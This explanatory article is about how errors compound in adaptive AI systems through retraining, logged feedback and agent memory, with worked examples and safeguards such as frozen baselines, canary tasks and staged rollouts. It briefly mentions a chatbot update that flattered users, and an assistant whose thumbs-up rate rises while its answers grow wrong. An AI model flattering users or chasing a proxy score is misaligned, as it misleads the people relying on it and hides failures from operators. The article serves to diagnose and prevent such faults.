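# How errors compound in AI systems that keep adapting, and how to catch them

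## What adaptive AI systems are and how their errors feed back

An adaptive AI system's weights, memory, prompts or settings keep changing after release in response to data from its use. Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its outputs, and in most AI products they stay fixed between releases. For example, a recommender retrains each night on the day's clicks, a coding assistant saves notes about what worked, and a company rewords its chatbot's standing instructions every week and keeps the wording that customers rate highest. These changes usually improve the system, but they can also make it worse while its metrics look good. This happened with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users.

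The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means that the definition covers systems that never change after release as well as those that adapt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) reproduces this definition for companies working out their obligations.

### What changes

Retraining changes a model's weights. *ENGRAM* (2026), a paper on how agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) can learn from their own work, gives the example of STaR, a method in which a model generates solutions, a filter keeps some of them, and the model is trained on those. Stored memory lets a system adapt without changing the weights. The system saves past cases, lessons or small reusable programs and looks them up when a similar job arrives. Its designers have to decide what to store,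 revise and discard, as *ReCreate* (2026) describes. Tuning a prompt changes the instructions and examples sent to the model with each request. Settings are everything else an operator can adjust from outside the model, such as how long an answer may be.

Research on "self-evolving agents" categorizes the parts that adapt slightly differently. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists the model, its context, its tools and its architecture, while *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists the model, memory, tools and workflow. Tools and workflows can be treated as settings here because they are outside the weights, and an engineer can read them and restore earlier versions. This is much harder with weights, where a bad lesson isn't stored as a line of text that an engineer can delete. A system can also combine forms of adaptation. The system in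 *ENGRAM* moves lessons from memory into weights, and before deleting the stored copy, it compares the updated model without the memory to the original model with it. A gate is a test like this one, which a change must pass before anyone keeps or releases it.

### One error, three turns

Drawn as a line of words, the process looks like this:

act → record → score → change → act again

An adaptive AI system answers a request or takes an action, and a log records what it did. A user rating, a test or another model then scores the result. The scores determine which examples are used for training, which notes stay in memory or which prompt is kept, and the changed system then handles new requests. A feedback loop is a path by which a system's outputs influence the data or scores that guide its next change. Here, the outputs do so through both the log and the scores.

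In an invented example, a shop's AI assistant answers 1,000 questions a week, and 100 of them ask how long a customer has to return a sale item. The right answer is 14 days. In the first week, the assistant gives that answer 90 times and says "30 days" the other 10. Customers like 30 days better, so they press thumbs-up on 80% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. Each weekend, the shop retrains the assistant on the answers that got a thumbs-up that week. For simplicity, the retrained assistant gives each answer in the same proportion as it appears in the training data.

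In the first week, customers approve of 8 wrong answers and 36 right ones. Wrong answers are 18% of those 44, so in the second week about 18 of the hundred customers hear "30 days". Repeating this calculation twice gives the rest of the table. Each week, customers approve of 60% of the answers to the other 900 questions.

| Week | Wrong answers per 100 refund questions | Thumbs-up on refund questions | Thumbs-up on all 1,000 questions |
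|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 44% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 18 | 47% | 58.7% |
| 3 | 31 | 52% | 59.2% |
| 4 | 47 | 59% | 59.9% |

After three turns, nearly half the refund customers get a false answer, yet the thumbs-up rate the shop optimises has risen every week. That rate is a proxy signal, a measurable quantity that an operator optimises in place of the quality she wants. Latency and test scores are other proxy signals.

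The odds of a wrong answer (wrong to right) start at 1:9. Each turn multiplies them by the approval rate of wrong answers divided by that of right ones, here 0.8/0.4 = 2, so they rise to 2:9, 4:9 and then 8:9. After *n* turns, they are the starting odds times 2 to the power *n*. Real retraining is messier, since models do not copy proportions exactly and old data usually stays in the mix, but the ratio is still the thing to look for because the error grows when it is above 1.

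### Positive and negative feedback

Suppose the shop waits a month before it asks for ratings. By then, customers who were wrongly promised "30 days" have had their returns refused. Approval of wrong answers drops to 20% and the ratio falls to one half, so the same steps as before now reduce the wrong answers from 10 in a hundred to about 5, then 3, then 1, and the error dies out.

In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with self-regulating machines, negative feedback reduces a deviation and positive feedback amplifies it. The terms don't indicate whether the result is good or bad. Do the Math's *The Magic of Feedback* (2026), a post on a blog hosted by the University of California, San Diego, illustrates positive feedback with the squeal of a microphone too near its speaker. The microphone picks up a little noise, the speaker plays it louder, and the cycle repeats until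 the equipment reaches its limit. The shop's error has a limit too, at 100 wrong answers out of 100. Threading a needle uses negative feedback, because you see that the thread is too far left and move it right.

People often use "positive feedback" and "negative feedback" in ways that differ from the engineering senses. In reviews, "positive feedback" means that a customer got more than she expected, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ explains. People also call any harmful spiral a "negative feedback loop". A 2009 post on the blog New Arthurian Economics describes a commentator, and by his account officials of the US Federal Reserve, using the phrase for a process in which lenders sell assets to cut their debts, the sales push prices down, and the lower prices leave the lenders more indebted relative to what they own. The blogger points out that an engineer would call this positive feedback because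 the process worsens itself. Most of the "negative feedback loops" that people report in AI products are also positive by this standard. Below, "feedback loop" with no adjective means the self-reinforcing kind.

### Loops that nobody drew

The refund loop is short enough for one team to see. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015), gave an early account of the harder case. The paper borrows the idea of technical debt from software engineering, where it means the extra work that later results from having moved fast. It describes hidden debt as dangerous "because it compounds silently".

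Sculley and colleagues described direct feedback loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data, and hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. If the product system improves, people click differently on the reviews, and the review system adapts to clicks that its own choices did not cause. The two systems can also belong to different companies. A bug in one investment firm's stock-market model can change the bids that another firm's model uses to make predictions. Hidden loops can also start when a team feeds another model's logged output into its own system without telling anyone.

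They suggested countering direct feedback loops by randomising some of what the model shows or keeping part of the data free of its influence. For hidden loops, they suggested little beyond restricting who can read a model's output. The paper reports engineering experience and does not measure how often such loops arise or how fast they grow, so it is better evidence that they exist than that they are common.

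### What makes an error silent

A silent error is a loss of quality that does not show up in any of the metrics being monitored. The refund error is the worst kind because customers cannot tell that "30 days" is false when they rate the answer, so the score is based on the same mistake. Collecting more ratings would measure their satisfaction more precisely without revealing the error.

Errors are also hard to notice when they affect few cases. If the assistant gets everything else right, its accuracy over all 1,000 questions is 99% in the first week and still above 95% in the fourth, when almost half the refund customers are misled. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, shows the same dilution in an example where a faulty version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. The error rate of the whole service rises to 1%, so the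 fault is barely visible on the overall chart, though it is obvious when each version is plotted separately. Sculley and colleagues likewise recommend measuring one slice of the data at a time.

Some changes are too small to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 ratings and an approval rate near 60%, chance alone typically moves the weekly figure by about 1.5 percentage points either way, which is as much as the shop's figure moved in all three turns together. A gate can make this worse if it compares each new version only with the one before it. If it allows a drop of up to one point, ten updates that each lose 0.8 points will all pass, and a system that began at 90% ends at 82%. Each of those updates brought a regression, which is a task or quality on which a new version does worse than an earlier one. The remedy is to compare every candidate with a frozen baseline, an old version that nobody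 alters. The gate would then stop the second update, which is 1.6 points below the baseline. Sculley and colleagues noted that every kind of feedback loop is harder to detect when it works gradually, as it may when a team updates its models infrequently.

### Bugs and drift

A one-off bug does its damage without any help from learning. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. A bug is usually less dramatic, failing at a steady rate for as long as the conditions that trigger it last, and it stops when somebody fixes the code. The effects of a compounding error can outlast the repair. If, in the fourth week, the shop repairs whatever first produced "30 days", the approved wrong answers are still in the training data, and the next retraining will bring them back.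 A repair can also do harm. Sculley and colleagues warn that a model trained on a miscalibrated input has probably adjusted to the fault, so correcting the input without notice can make the model's predictions worse.

Drift, by contrast, comes from a change in the world. If the shop extends its return period to 21 days, the answer "14 days" becomes wrong even though the assistant hasn't changed. The frozen baseline helps to tell drift from a compounding error. Both it and the live system answer this week's questions, and both are marked against this week's correct answers. If both have got worse, the world has probably changed. If the frozen version still does well and the live one does not, the updates introduced the fault. Drift and compounding can also occur together, since a change in the world may cause the first wrong answer and a feedback loop may then multiply it.

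### Where the three safeguards come from

A held-out benchmark is a set of test tasks used only to judge the system, never to train, tune or choose it. It measures whether a new version does better than the old one on cases that did not shape the new version. The idea comes from statistics. A formula with enough adjustable parts will fit the random quirks of the data used to build it, so its score on those data overstates how well it will predict anything new. Statisticians therefore fit a formula on one part of the data and test it on another, and machine learning adopted this practice as the split between training set and test set. For the shop, the benchmark would include refund questions, marked against the written returns policy and never against customers' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

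Canary tasks check only whether the live system still does what it did last week. Each is a fixed task with a known good result, which the operator runs repeatedly on that system. In an older use of known-answer checks, a medical laboratory runs a sample of known concentration through its analyser along with the patients' blood, and a wrong reading means that the machine needs attention. Google recommends something similar for web services. A "not found" error may mean that a user mistyped an address or that the server has lost a page, so engineers have a monitor request a particular page that should exist. The shop could put its sale-item question to the assistant twenty times a week. If one answer in ten is wrong, the chance of catching at least one wrong answer in the first week is 88%. These checks would miss errors about refunds unless the shop had also included a question about them.

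In a staged rollout, the operator releases a change to growing shares of users, with a check before each increase. This shows how the change behaves with real users, which tests cannot settle in advance, and limits how many users suffer if it behaves badly. The first small stage is called the canary release. *Canary Analysis* (2018), an article in the magazine *acmqueue*, traces the name to the Scottish physiologist John Scott Haldane, who proposed in 1913 that a caged canary be carried into mines to detect dangerous gas. In software, the canary is the part of the service that runs the new version, so a canary release is different from a canary task. If the check goes badly, the operator returns users to an earlier version, which is called a rollback. According to *Canary Release*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, the chat company IMVU automated this early on with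 a system that monitored business metrics and withdrew a release when they fell by a statistically significant amount.

A staged rollout can catch only the problems that its metric measures. The shop's second-week assistant scores higher on thumbs-up than the first, so it would pass every stage judged on that metric. A stage can also end before the harm appears. *Canary Release* gives minutes or hours as the expected length of a canary stage, which is far too short for a customer to find out that her return has been refused. Measuring slow effects requires a holdback group, which is a set of users whom the operator keeps on the old version for months for comparison.

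*AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, a page of guidance for agent builders from the cloud provider AWS, opens with the warning that agents "degrade quietly when no one is watching". AWS tells engineers to compare current behaviour periodically with "golden-path examples", to test every change of prompt or configuration offline against benchmarks, and then to release it gradually. It also recommends alarms on the system that collects feedback, since that can fail silently too. AWS sells the evaluation service that the page recommends and offers no data on how much the routine catches, so the page shows what counts as good practice but little about how well it works. Its central rule is to validate changes before deploying them and never to let an agent modify itself at runtime, because AWS warns that one bad automatic update reaches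 every running agent. An agent that saves its own lessons after each job breaks that rule whenever it saves one that nobody has tested.

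## Tracing loops through retraining data

In the refund example, customers' ratings carried the mistake from one week to the next. Ratings are easy to notice because somebody has to ask for them. A model can also shape its next training set through records that people rarely think of as feedback, such as crime reports, hospital charts or text on the web. Developers can find these loops by asking whether a given row of the training data would still exist, and have the same contents, if the model had decided differently.

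### Patrols and recorded crime

Predictive policing software uses past incidents to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces this process to one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. Each day the officer visits one neighbourhood, chosen at random with probability proportional to its number of recorded incidents. If she finds a crime, she adds it to the record. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day someone draws a ball to choose the neighbourhood, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime there.

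The goal is for each neighbourhood's share of patrols to match its share of crime. The model makes this easier by assuming that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they patrol.

Suppose patrols find a crime on 20% of visits to neighbourhood A and 10% of visits to neighbourhood B. A should then get two thirds of the patrols. Each neighbourhood starts with ten incidents on file, so the patrols split evenly at first. The table shows what happens on average.

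| Visits so far | Incidents on file, A | Incidents on file, B | Share of patrols going to A | Share of new incidents coming from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 67% |
| 250 | 40 | 20 | 67% | 80% |
| 1,050 | 160 | 40 | 80% | 89% |
| 3,850 | 640 | 80 | 89% | 94% |
| 14,250 | 2,560 | 160 | 94% | 97% |

After 250 visits the patrol share is exactly right, and an audit that week would find no fault. But A now gets twice as many visits as B, and each visit to A is twice as likely to find something, so four in five new incidents come from A. If *p* is the share of patrols going to A, the share of new incidents from A is 0.2*p* / (0.2*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)), which simplifies to 2*p*/(1 + *p*). This is larger than *p* for every value between 0 and 1. Patrols therefore keep shifting towards A, and the two shares agree only once A gets every patrol.

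A gap smaller than two to one causes the same drift, only more slowly. Ensign and colleagues showed that with true rates of 10% and 11%, all the patrols eventually go to the neighbourhood with 11%. Old incidents also slow the drift, which is why the later rows of the table take thousands of visits. If the department used only its latest batch of records, a two-to-one gap would double the odds every round, as happened in the refund shop.

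When the rates are equal, each neighbourhood's share of new incidents matches its share of patrols, so nothing pushes the split towards either neighbourhood or corrects early luck. The long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. If each neighbourhood starts with one incident, every final split is equally likely. If A starts with 30 and B with 10, perhaps because officers used to favour A, then A's long-run share of patrols will average three quarters, even though the two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime.

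Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with data for Oakland, California, that Lum and Isaac had assembled for an earlier study. The two regions with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379, and estimates of drug use there implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Those rates would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first region, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn sent practically all of them there. The researchers then simulated PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles used, and its estimates varied widely between runs and did not settle near the true shares. These simulations use estimated crime, so they show how the method behaves without intervention, not what any police force did.

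On any day, the chance of a new incident from A is *p* × 0.2, because the officer has to go there and then find something. The correction divides each incident's weight by the chance of the visit, which cancels *p*: *p* × 0.2 × 1/*p* = 0.2. For B, the same step gives 0.1. The weighted file then grows twice as fast for A as for B wherever the patrols go, and A's share of patrols settles at two thirds.

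If A gets 80% of 1,000 visits, its 800 visits produce 160 incidents and B's 200 visits produce 20, a raw ratio of eight to one. Dividing each count by the corresponding share of visits gives weighted counts of 160/0.8 = 200 for A and 20/0.2 = 100 for B, a ratio of two to one.

Survey statisticians use the same weights, in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. Ensign and colleagues preferred to discard records. They keep an incident from A with a probability equal to B's chance of a visit, and an incident from B with a probability equal to A's chance, which leaves 32 and 16 incidents in the example. This discards most of the data, but a police department can do it without changing the vendor's code. In the simulations, the filtered urn approached the true shares, and PredPol fluctuated around them.

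Both versions require the department to log the chance of each visit at the time. Neither works for a neighbourhood whose chance is zero, since there are no incidents to weight. Estimates are also unstable where the chance is very small. If officers visit a neighbourhood on 1% of days, each incident there counts a hundred times. The weights also correct only for where officers went. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy may fail if officers overlook some kinds of crime, or record behaviour in one place that they ignore in another.

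Calls from residents reduce the problem, because people report crimes whether or not a patrol is near, but they don't remove it. In the worked example, giving reported and discovered incidents equal weight in the paper's formula lowers the resting point from 100% to about 73%, which is still above the correct 67%. Lending and hiring data have a similar gap, but they have no equivalent of residents' calls. For example, a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

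### Warnings that work

A hospital keeps a record of each patient whatever its model predicts, but the prediction can change the outcome in that record. Theorists call such predictions performative. Suppose that 100 patients arrive with the same dangerous pattern of test results, and that 50 of them would die under ordinary care. A model raises an alarm for all 100, the staff give extra treatment and save 20, and 30 die. The charts now show a 30% death rate for that pattern, and the 20 patients who were saved look like false alarms. If the alarm is set to go off at a 40% risk of death, a model retrained on that year's charts raises no alarm, the extra treatment stops, and 50 of the next 100 patients die. The next retraining brings the alarm back. This is negative feedback with a year's delay, so the estimated risk swings between 50% and 30% instead of moving steadily in one direction.

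In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this with the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. Their 2022 preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, describes the procedure. They divided the records into ten periods and trained a model to predict deaths in one of them. They then imitated its use in the next period by changing some correctly predicted deaths to survivals, retrained the model on the altered records, and repeated the process. After each retraining, they set the alarm threshold so that the model caught 90% of deaths, and measured its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it raises no alarm.

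Even at the lowest setting, where treatment averted only 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted, a single retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 in the preprint's main example. False alarms therefore rose from 56 to 73 in every 100 survivors. In the published paper, one retraining reduced specificity by 9% to 39% of its original value. The loss grew as doctors followed the model more and as their treatment worked better, and most of it came in the first one or two rounds of retraining. Successful treatment may not explain all of the loss, because the simulation also turned 1% of correct all-clears into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model raised no alarm.

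The team tried adding a column that marked patients whose care a prediction had influenced, and separately tried removing those patients from the training data. Neither repair fully restored specificity. Models gave the extra column too much weight, and removing patients made deaths, already uncommon, even rarer in the remaining data. Both repairs also require knowing which alarms doctors acted on. Vaid and colleagues concluded that no single way of updating seems to work everywhere.

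The damage can also pass from one model to another. In a second scenario, the hospital used a model that predicted kidney injury and later trained a new one to predict death. Preventing a kidney injury sometimes prevents a death, so the first model had changed the labels used to train the second. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. An engineer who traced only the new model's predictions would miss the cause. This is a medical example of the hidden loops that Sculley and colleagues described.

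### False alarms that come true

A wrong prediction can also cause the outcome it predicted. Suppose a model classifies a patient as dying when she could recover. Her doctors move her to palliative care, she dies, and her chart then records the prediction as correct. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with about 31,000 intensive-care stays from Boston, roughly 10% of which ended in death. Wherever the model wrongly predicted a death, they changed the recorded outcome to match and then updated the model. When the simulated doctors always followed the model, its false alarm rate rose from an initial 20% with repeated updates.

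AUC, a commonly reported measure of model quality, hardly changed in the simulation. It is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, so it depends only on the order of patients. Updating the model left that order roughly the same, even as the line between "will die" and "will live" moved towards healthier people.

Adam and colleagues suggested watching for a suspicious jump, after the model's release, in the share of recorded deaths it had predicted. How early this test worked depended on how many patients the model was first trained on. With 1,000 training patients and an initial false alarm rate of 10%, the test needed 60 new patients, and the model's false alarm rate was still 10% by then. With 100 training patients, the test needed 40 new patients, but the model's false alarm rate had reached 26.5% by then.

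Their follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), asked which design choices make the errors grow faster. The authors trained models on the patients of 1996 to 1998, updated them every year up to 2019, and tested each version on the following year's patients. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm comes true, and expressly left out deaths that a correct warning averts. They found that:

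- Choosing the alarm threshold for the best initial score gave a false alarm rate of 19%. A threshold with a slightly lower initial score and a 9% rate produced a better model in the long run.
- At a false alarm rate of 20%, large neural networks deteriorated much faster than a simple logistic regression, because they have enough capacity to fit the corrupted labels. Standard techniques that limit this kind of fitting helped a lot.
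- When the team kept all the old data and added to it, frequent updates did no more harm than rare ones. When they kept only a moving window of recent data, frequent updates were clearly worse.

Removing the records of every patient the model had predicted would die worked better on the hospital data than more elaborate repairs. Methods for identifying individual mislabelled records did poorly, and none of those tested on a separate set of credit records beat chance. Hospitals often run a "silent trial" before release, in which the model makes predictions that no doctor sees. Such a trial cannot reveal the problem, because its predictions don't affect patients' care.

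Retraining raises the false alarm rate in both sets of simulations, but the model's recorded scores are too high when false alarms come true and too low when good warnings prevent deaths. A hospital that judged the model only by its patient records could therefore keep it in the first case and discard it in the second.

Leaving the model alone is also risky. In the 2020 simulation, a model that was not updated after 1997 performed better than one that learned from corrupted labels, but clearly worse than one that learned from clean labels. Patients also change, and ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the first wave of COVID-19 altered the pattern of sepsis alerts so much that one hospital temporarily switched them off.

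The clinical evidence here comes from simulations that edit old records. The size of the effect depends on how often doctors follow the model, which a hospital rarely knows in advance. Adam and colleagues cite one analysis of a system in real use, which found that Zillow's automatic house valuations amplified pricing errors, particularly when the valuations were too high.

### Training on the model's own text

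An editorial published with the study by Vaid and colleagues compared the study's results to model collapse, in which language models deteriorate when they learn from their own output. In model collapse, the output goes directly into the training set as an example to imitate, without first influencing a patrol or a patient's care.

Chance alone can start the loss of rare items. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and a model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents. The probability that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. If none does, a second model that learns only from those documents will never mention it, and neither will any model after that. If the disease survives the first round, it can still disappear by chance in the next. After five rounds, about 73% of such rare items are gone. Real models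 generalise and do not simply count, so the figures are only illustrative, but the direction agrees with the best-known experiments, which Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises those experiments as showing that rare events vanished and the models' behaviour narrowed.

Writing more documents each time delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable for data that follow a bell curve if each generation's output completely replaces the previous training set. It recommends keeping some real data rather than generating larger batches, and argues that even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference.

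The main reply to warnings about model collapse is that few people would throw the original data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) examined whether it matters if generated data replace the earlier data or are added to them, using linear models, which are simple enough to solve exactly. Each generated batch contains new random noise. If the batch replaces everything before it, the next model takes on all of that noise, and the squared error after *n* rounds is proportional to 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is *n*. If the data accumulate, the *n*th batch is only 1/*n* of the total, so its noise shifts the model 1/*n* as much and adds 1/*n*² as much to the squared error. The squared error is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.64.

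The paper also looked at a compromise, in which the training set grows as fast as it does with accumulation but holds only text from the latest model. The error is then proportional to the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times its starting value with replacement, 5.2 times with the compromise and 1.6 times with accumulation. So keeping the old data limits the error more than enlarging the training set alone does.

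Other theorists were not persuaded. *Context Collapse* reports "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) quotes researchers who hold that mixing in real data will not help unless the generated share shrinks almost to zero. It replies that when generated data accumulates alongside real data, the real share falls towards zero, yet the error stays bounded. On this view, a fixed share of real data is enough to prevent runaway error but is not necessary.

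Much of this disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* defines it as error that grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as a model doing significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model whose error levels off at 1.6 times its original value has not collapsed by the first definition but may well have by the second. The strong result is also compatible with bounded error, since a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

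Work from 2026 mostly treats collapse as conditional. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) says it depends on how good the first model was, how much real data remains, and how the training set grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still warns that a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse, but cites a proof that a high enough ratio of real data keeps training stable. There is less evidence on commercial models. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy and so a weak source on this point, calls the published evidence about recent releases "mixed" and notes that the companies have mostly not disclosed how much generated text they filter out.

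For someone who retrains a product on its own logs, replacing the original data is clearly the worst choice. Adding the logs to the original data is much safer but can still reduce quality. Developers can measure the loss by comparing the resulting model with one trained on an equal amount of human data.

Keeping old data also cannot repair a biased process for collecting new data. The police department in the urn model never deleted an incident, but its patrols still drifted. A steady supply of independent human labels helps more. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that retraining can make a model more useful while amplifying its biases, and it gives an upper limit on the bias for one case. If each retraining adds at most a small bias δ, and every new batch contains *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the model, the total bias stays below δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*. With one human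 label for every three from the model, the limit is 4δ. The refund shop did not meet the condition that each retraining adds only a small bias, so this limit does not apply to it.

### A checklist for tracing loops

1. List every source of data that retraining uses, and write beside each one where its labels come from. They may come from an event outside the system, from a person who had already seen the model's output, or from a model. Include data that another team's model writes or influences, as the kidney model influenced the records of deaths.

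2. For each source, ask which decisions of the system have to happen before a row can appear. Log the probability of each such decision when the system makes it, because nobody can reconstruct the weights later without it.

3. Ask which predictions could change the outcome they forecast, and log who saw each one and what they did. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends that health systems track every patient whom a model's predictions affect.

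4. Write down the data that the system prevented from existing. Examples are crimes in streets without patrols, repayments by rejected applicants, what would have happened to treated patients without the alarm, and rare subjects that the model never wrote about. No amount of reweighting will recover a case that had no chance of entering the data.

5. Collect a small sample of that missing data on purpose. A police department can choose a few patrols at random. A hospital can't withhold treatment at random, but Adam and colleagues suggest recording doctors' opinions before and after they see the prediction, for a random fraction of patients.

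6. Label generated text when the model produces it, store the original data where no update can overwrite them, and note the ratio of human to generated material at every retraining.

7. Before release, run several rounds of retraining on old data with the model's influence simulated, as the hospital studies did. Try more than one guess about how often people will follow the model.

8. After each retraining, score the new version and a frozen baseline on labels from before the system's first release as well as on recent ones. If the new version wins on recent labels and loses on the old ones, either the world has changed or the model has been writing its own answers. The logs from steps 2 and 3 help to separate the two.

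## Tracing loops through an agent's memory

An agent can get worse even if nobody retrains it. Suppose the shop stops retraining its assistant and instead gives it a memory of past questions and answers. Each new prompt then includes the most similar saved cases as examples. If one of them promises 30 days to return a sale item, the assistant will probably promise 30 days again and save that answer too. Retraining fed the refund error back into the assistant once a week, but a memory can do so with every question.

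Most memories contain records, rules or both. A record is a log of one task, with the steps the agent took and the result. A rule is a lesson a model has drawn from records, such as "customers can return sale items within 30 days". Researchers call records "trajectories" and rules "abstractions", and a rule with detailed instructions is often called a "skill". Rules take up less space than the records they come from and are easier to apply to a new task, but the model that writes a rule has to guess which details mattered.

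### Copying old answers

Copying spreads errors further when the agent follows its examples more closely. Suppose the assistant errs on 10% of questions when the retrieved example is right and on 90% when it is wrong. If a share *w* of the saved answers is wrong, its error rate is 0.1 + 0.8*w*. Suppose it starts with 100 correct answers and saves every new one. By the time the memory holds 1,000 answers, about 18% of them are wrong and the assistant errs on 25% of questions. At 10,000 answers it errs on 34%, and the rate keeps rising towards 50%. A check that keeps out 80% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones would hold the error rate at about 12%.

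Those percentages are invented, but *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of copying in three agents built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong, Lin and colleagues call this experience-following.

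Each agent began with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,400 tasks. The table shows how often each agent succeeded under four policies for saving new work.

| What the agent saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
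| Work that matched the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing new, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. Saving only what a language model approved helped greatly with health records, but in driving the agent still did worse than with its starting memory. The last policy, which stands in for a careful human reviewer, needs the right answer to every task. Few operators have that, so its scores show roughly what selection could achieve with a very good judge.

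To test whether bad examples pass on their errors or are simply unhelpful, Xiong and colleagues compared the driving agent with a version that retrieved the same cases but saw the correct path in each. The agent that saw its own old paths did worse from the start. When it had saved everything, or everything a language model approved, the gap widened as it worked through more tasks. Under the strictest policy for saving, the gap closed. The two versions differed only in whether the stored paths were right, so these results are good evidence that the errors propagate. Copying also does harm before any loop has formed. When the researchers added random errors to the driving agent's starting examples and let it save nothing new, its performance fell sharply within 500 tasks.

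### Rules that come back

Suppose the shop's manager finds the 30-day rule in the assistant's memory and deletes it. The conversations in which the assistant followed the rule are still on file, and in many of them the customer hears "30 days" and leaves satisfied. The next time the assistant searches its records for lessons, it writes the rule again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction.

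They divide one turn of the loop into three probabilities:

- the chance that the records under review include one made while a faulty rule was in the prompt
- the chance that the agent then writes a faulty rule
- the chance that the memory accepts it.

If these probabilities are 50%, 40% and 90%, then 18% of reviews (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9) add a faulty rule in this way. Deleting the original rule doesn't change the records or any rules the agent has already derived from them. An operator can reduce the first probability to zero by excluding every affected record, or reduce the last by checking new rules before adding them to the memory.

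Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, in which the agent saves records and results but does not save rules. For each new task, it either reads a few similar records directly or has the model write guidance from them, which it discards after the task. The guidance can be action patterns or a plan drawn from successes, or warnings drawn from failures. The agent chooses among these options by comparing how well each did on up to ten similar past tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call needed to write guidance and a bonus for options it has rarely tried.

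The paper illustrates this with an agent that has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. In earlier attempts at similar tasks, the agent tried to heat a tomato without picking it up, put a potato on the table cold, and searched the cupboards for a microwave that the opening description had already listed. The model turns these failures into three warnings. The agent then completes the task in six steps, saves the record and discards the warnings.

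To compare the designs, the researchers ran ten rounds of 50 training tasks each. After every round they froze the memory and tested the agent on held-out tasks. These were household chores in a text game (ALFWorld), purchases in a simulated shop (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). The team used three models whose weights anyone can download, and ran each combination three times. The success rates after the tenth round were:

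| Model and benchmark | Records only | Rules only | Records and rules | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
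| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

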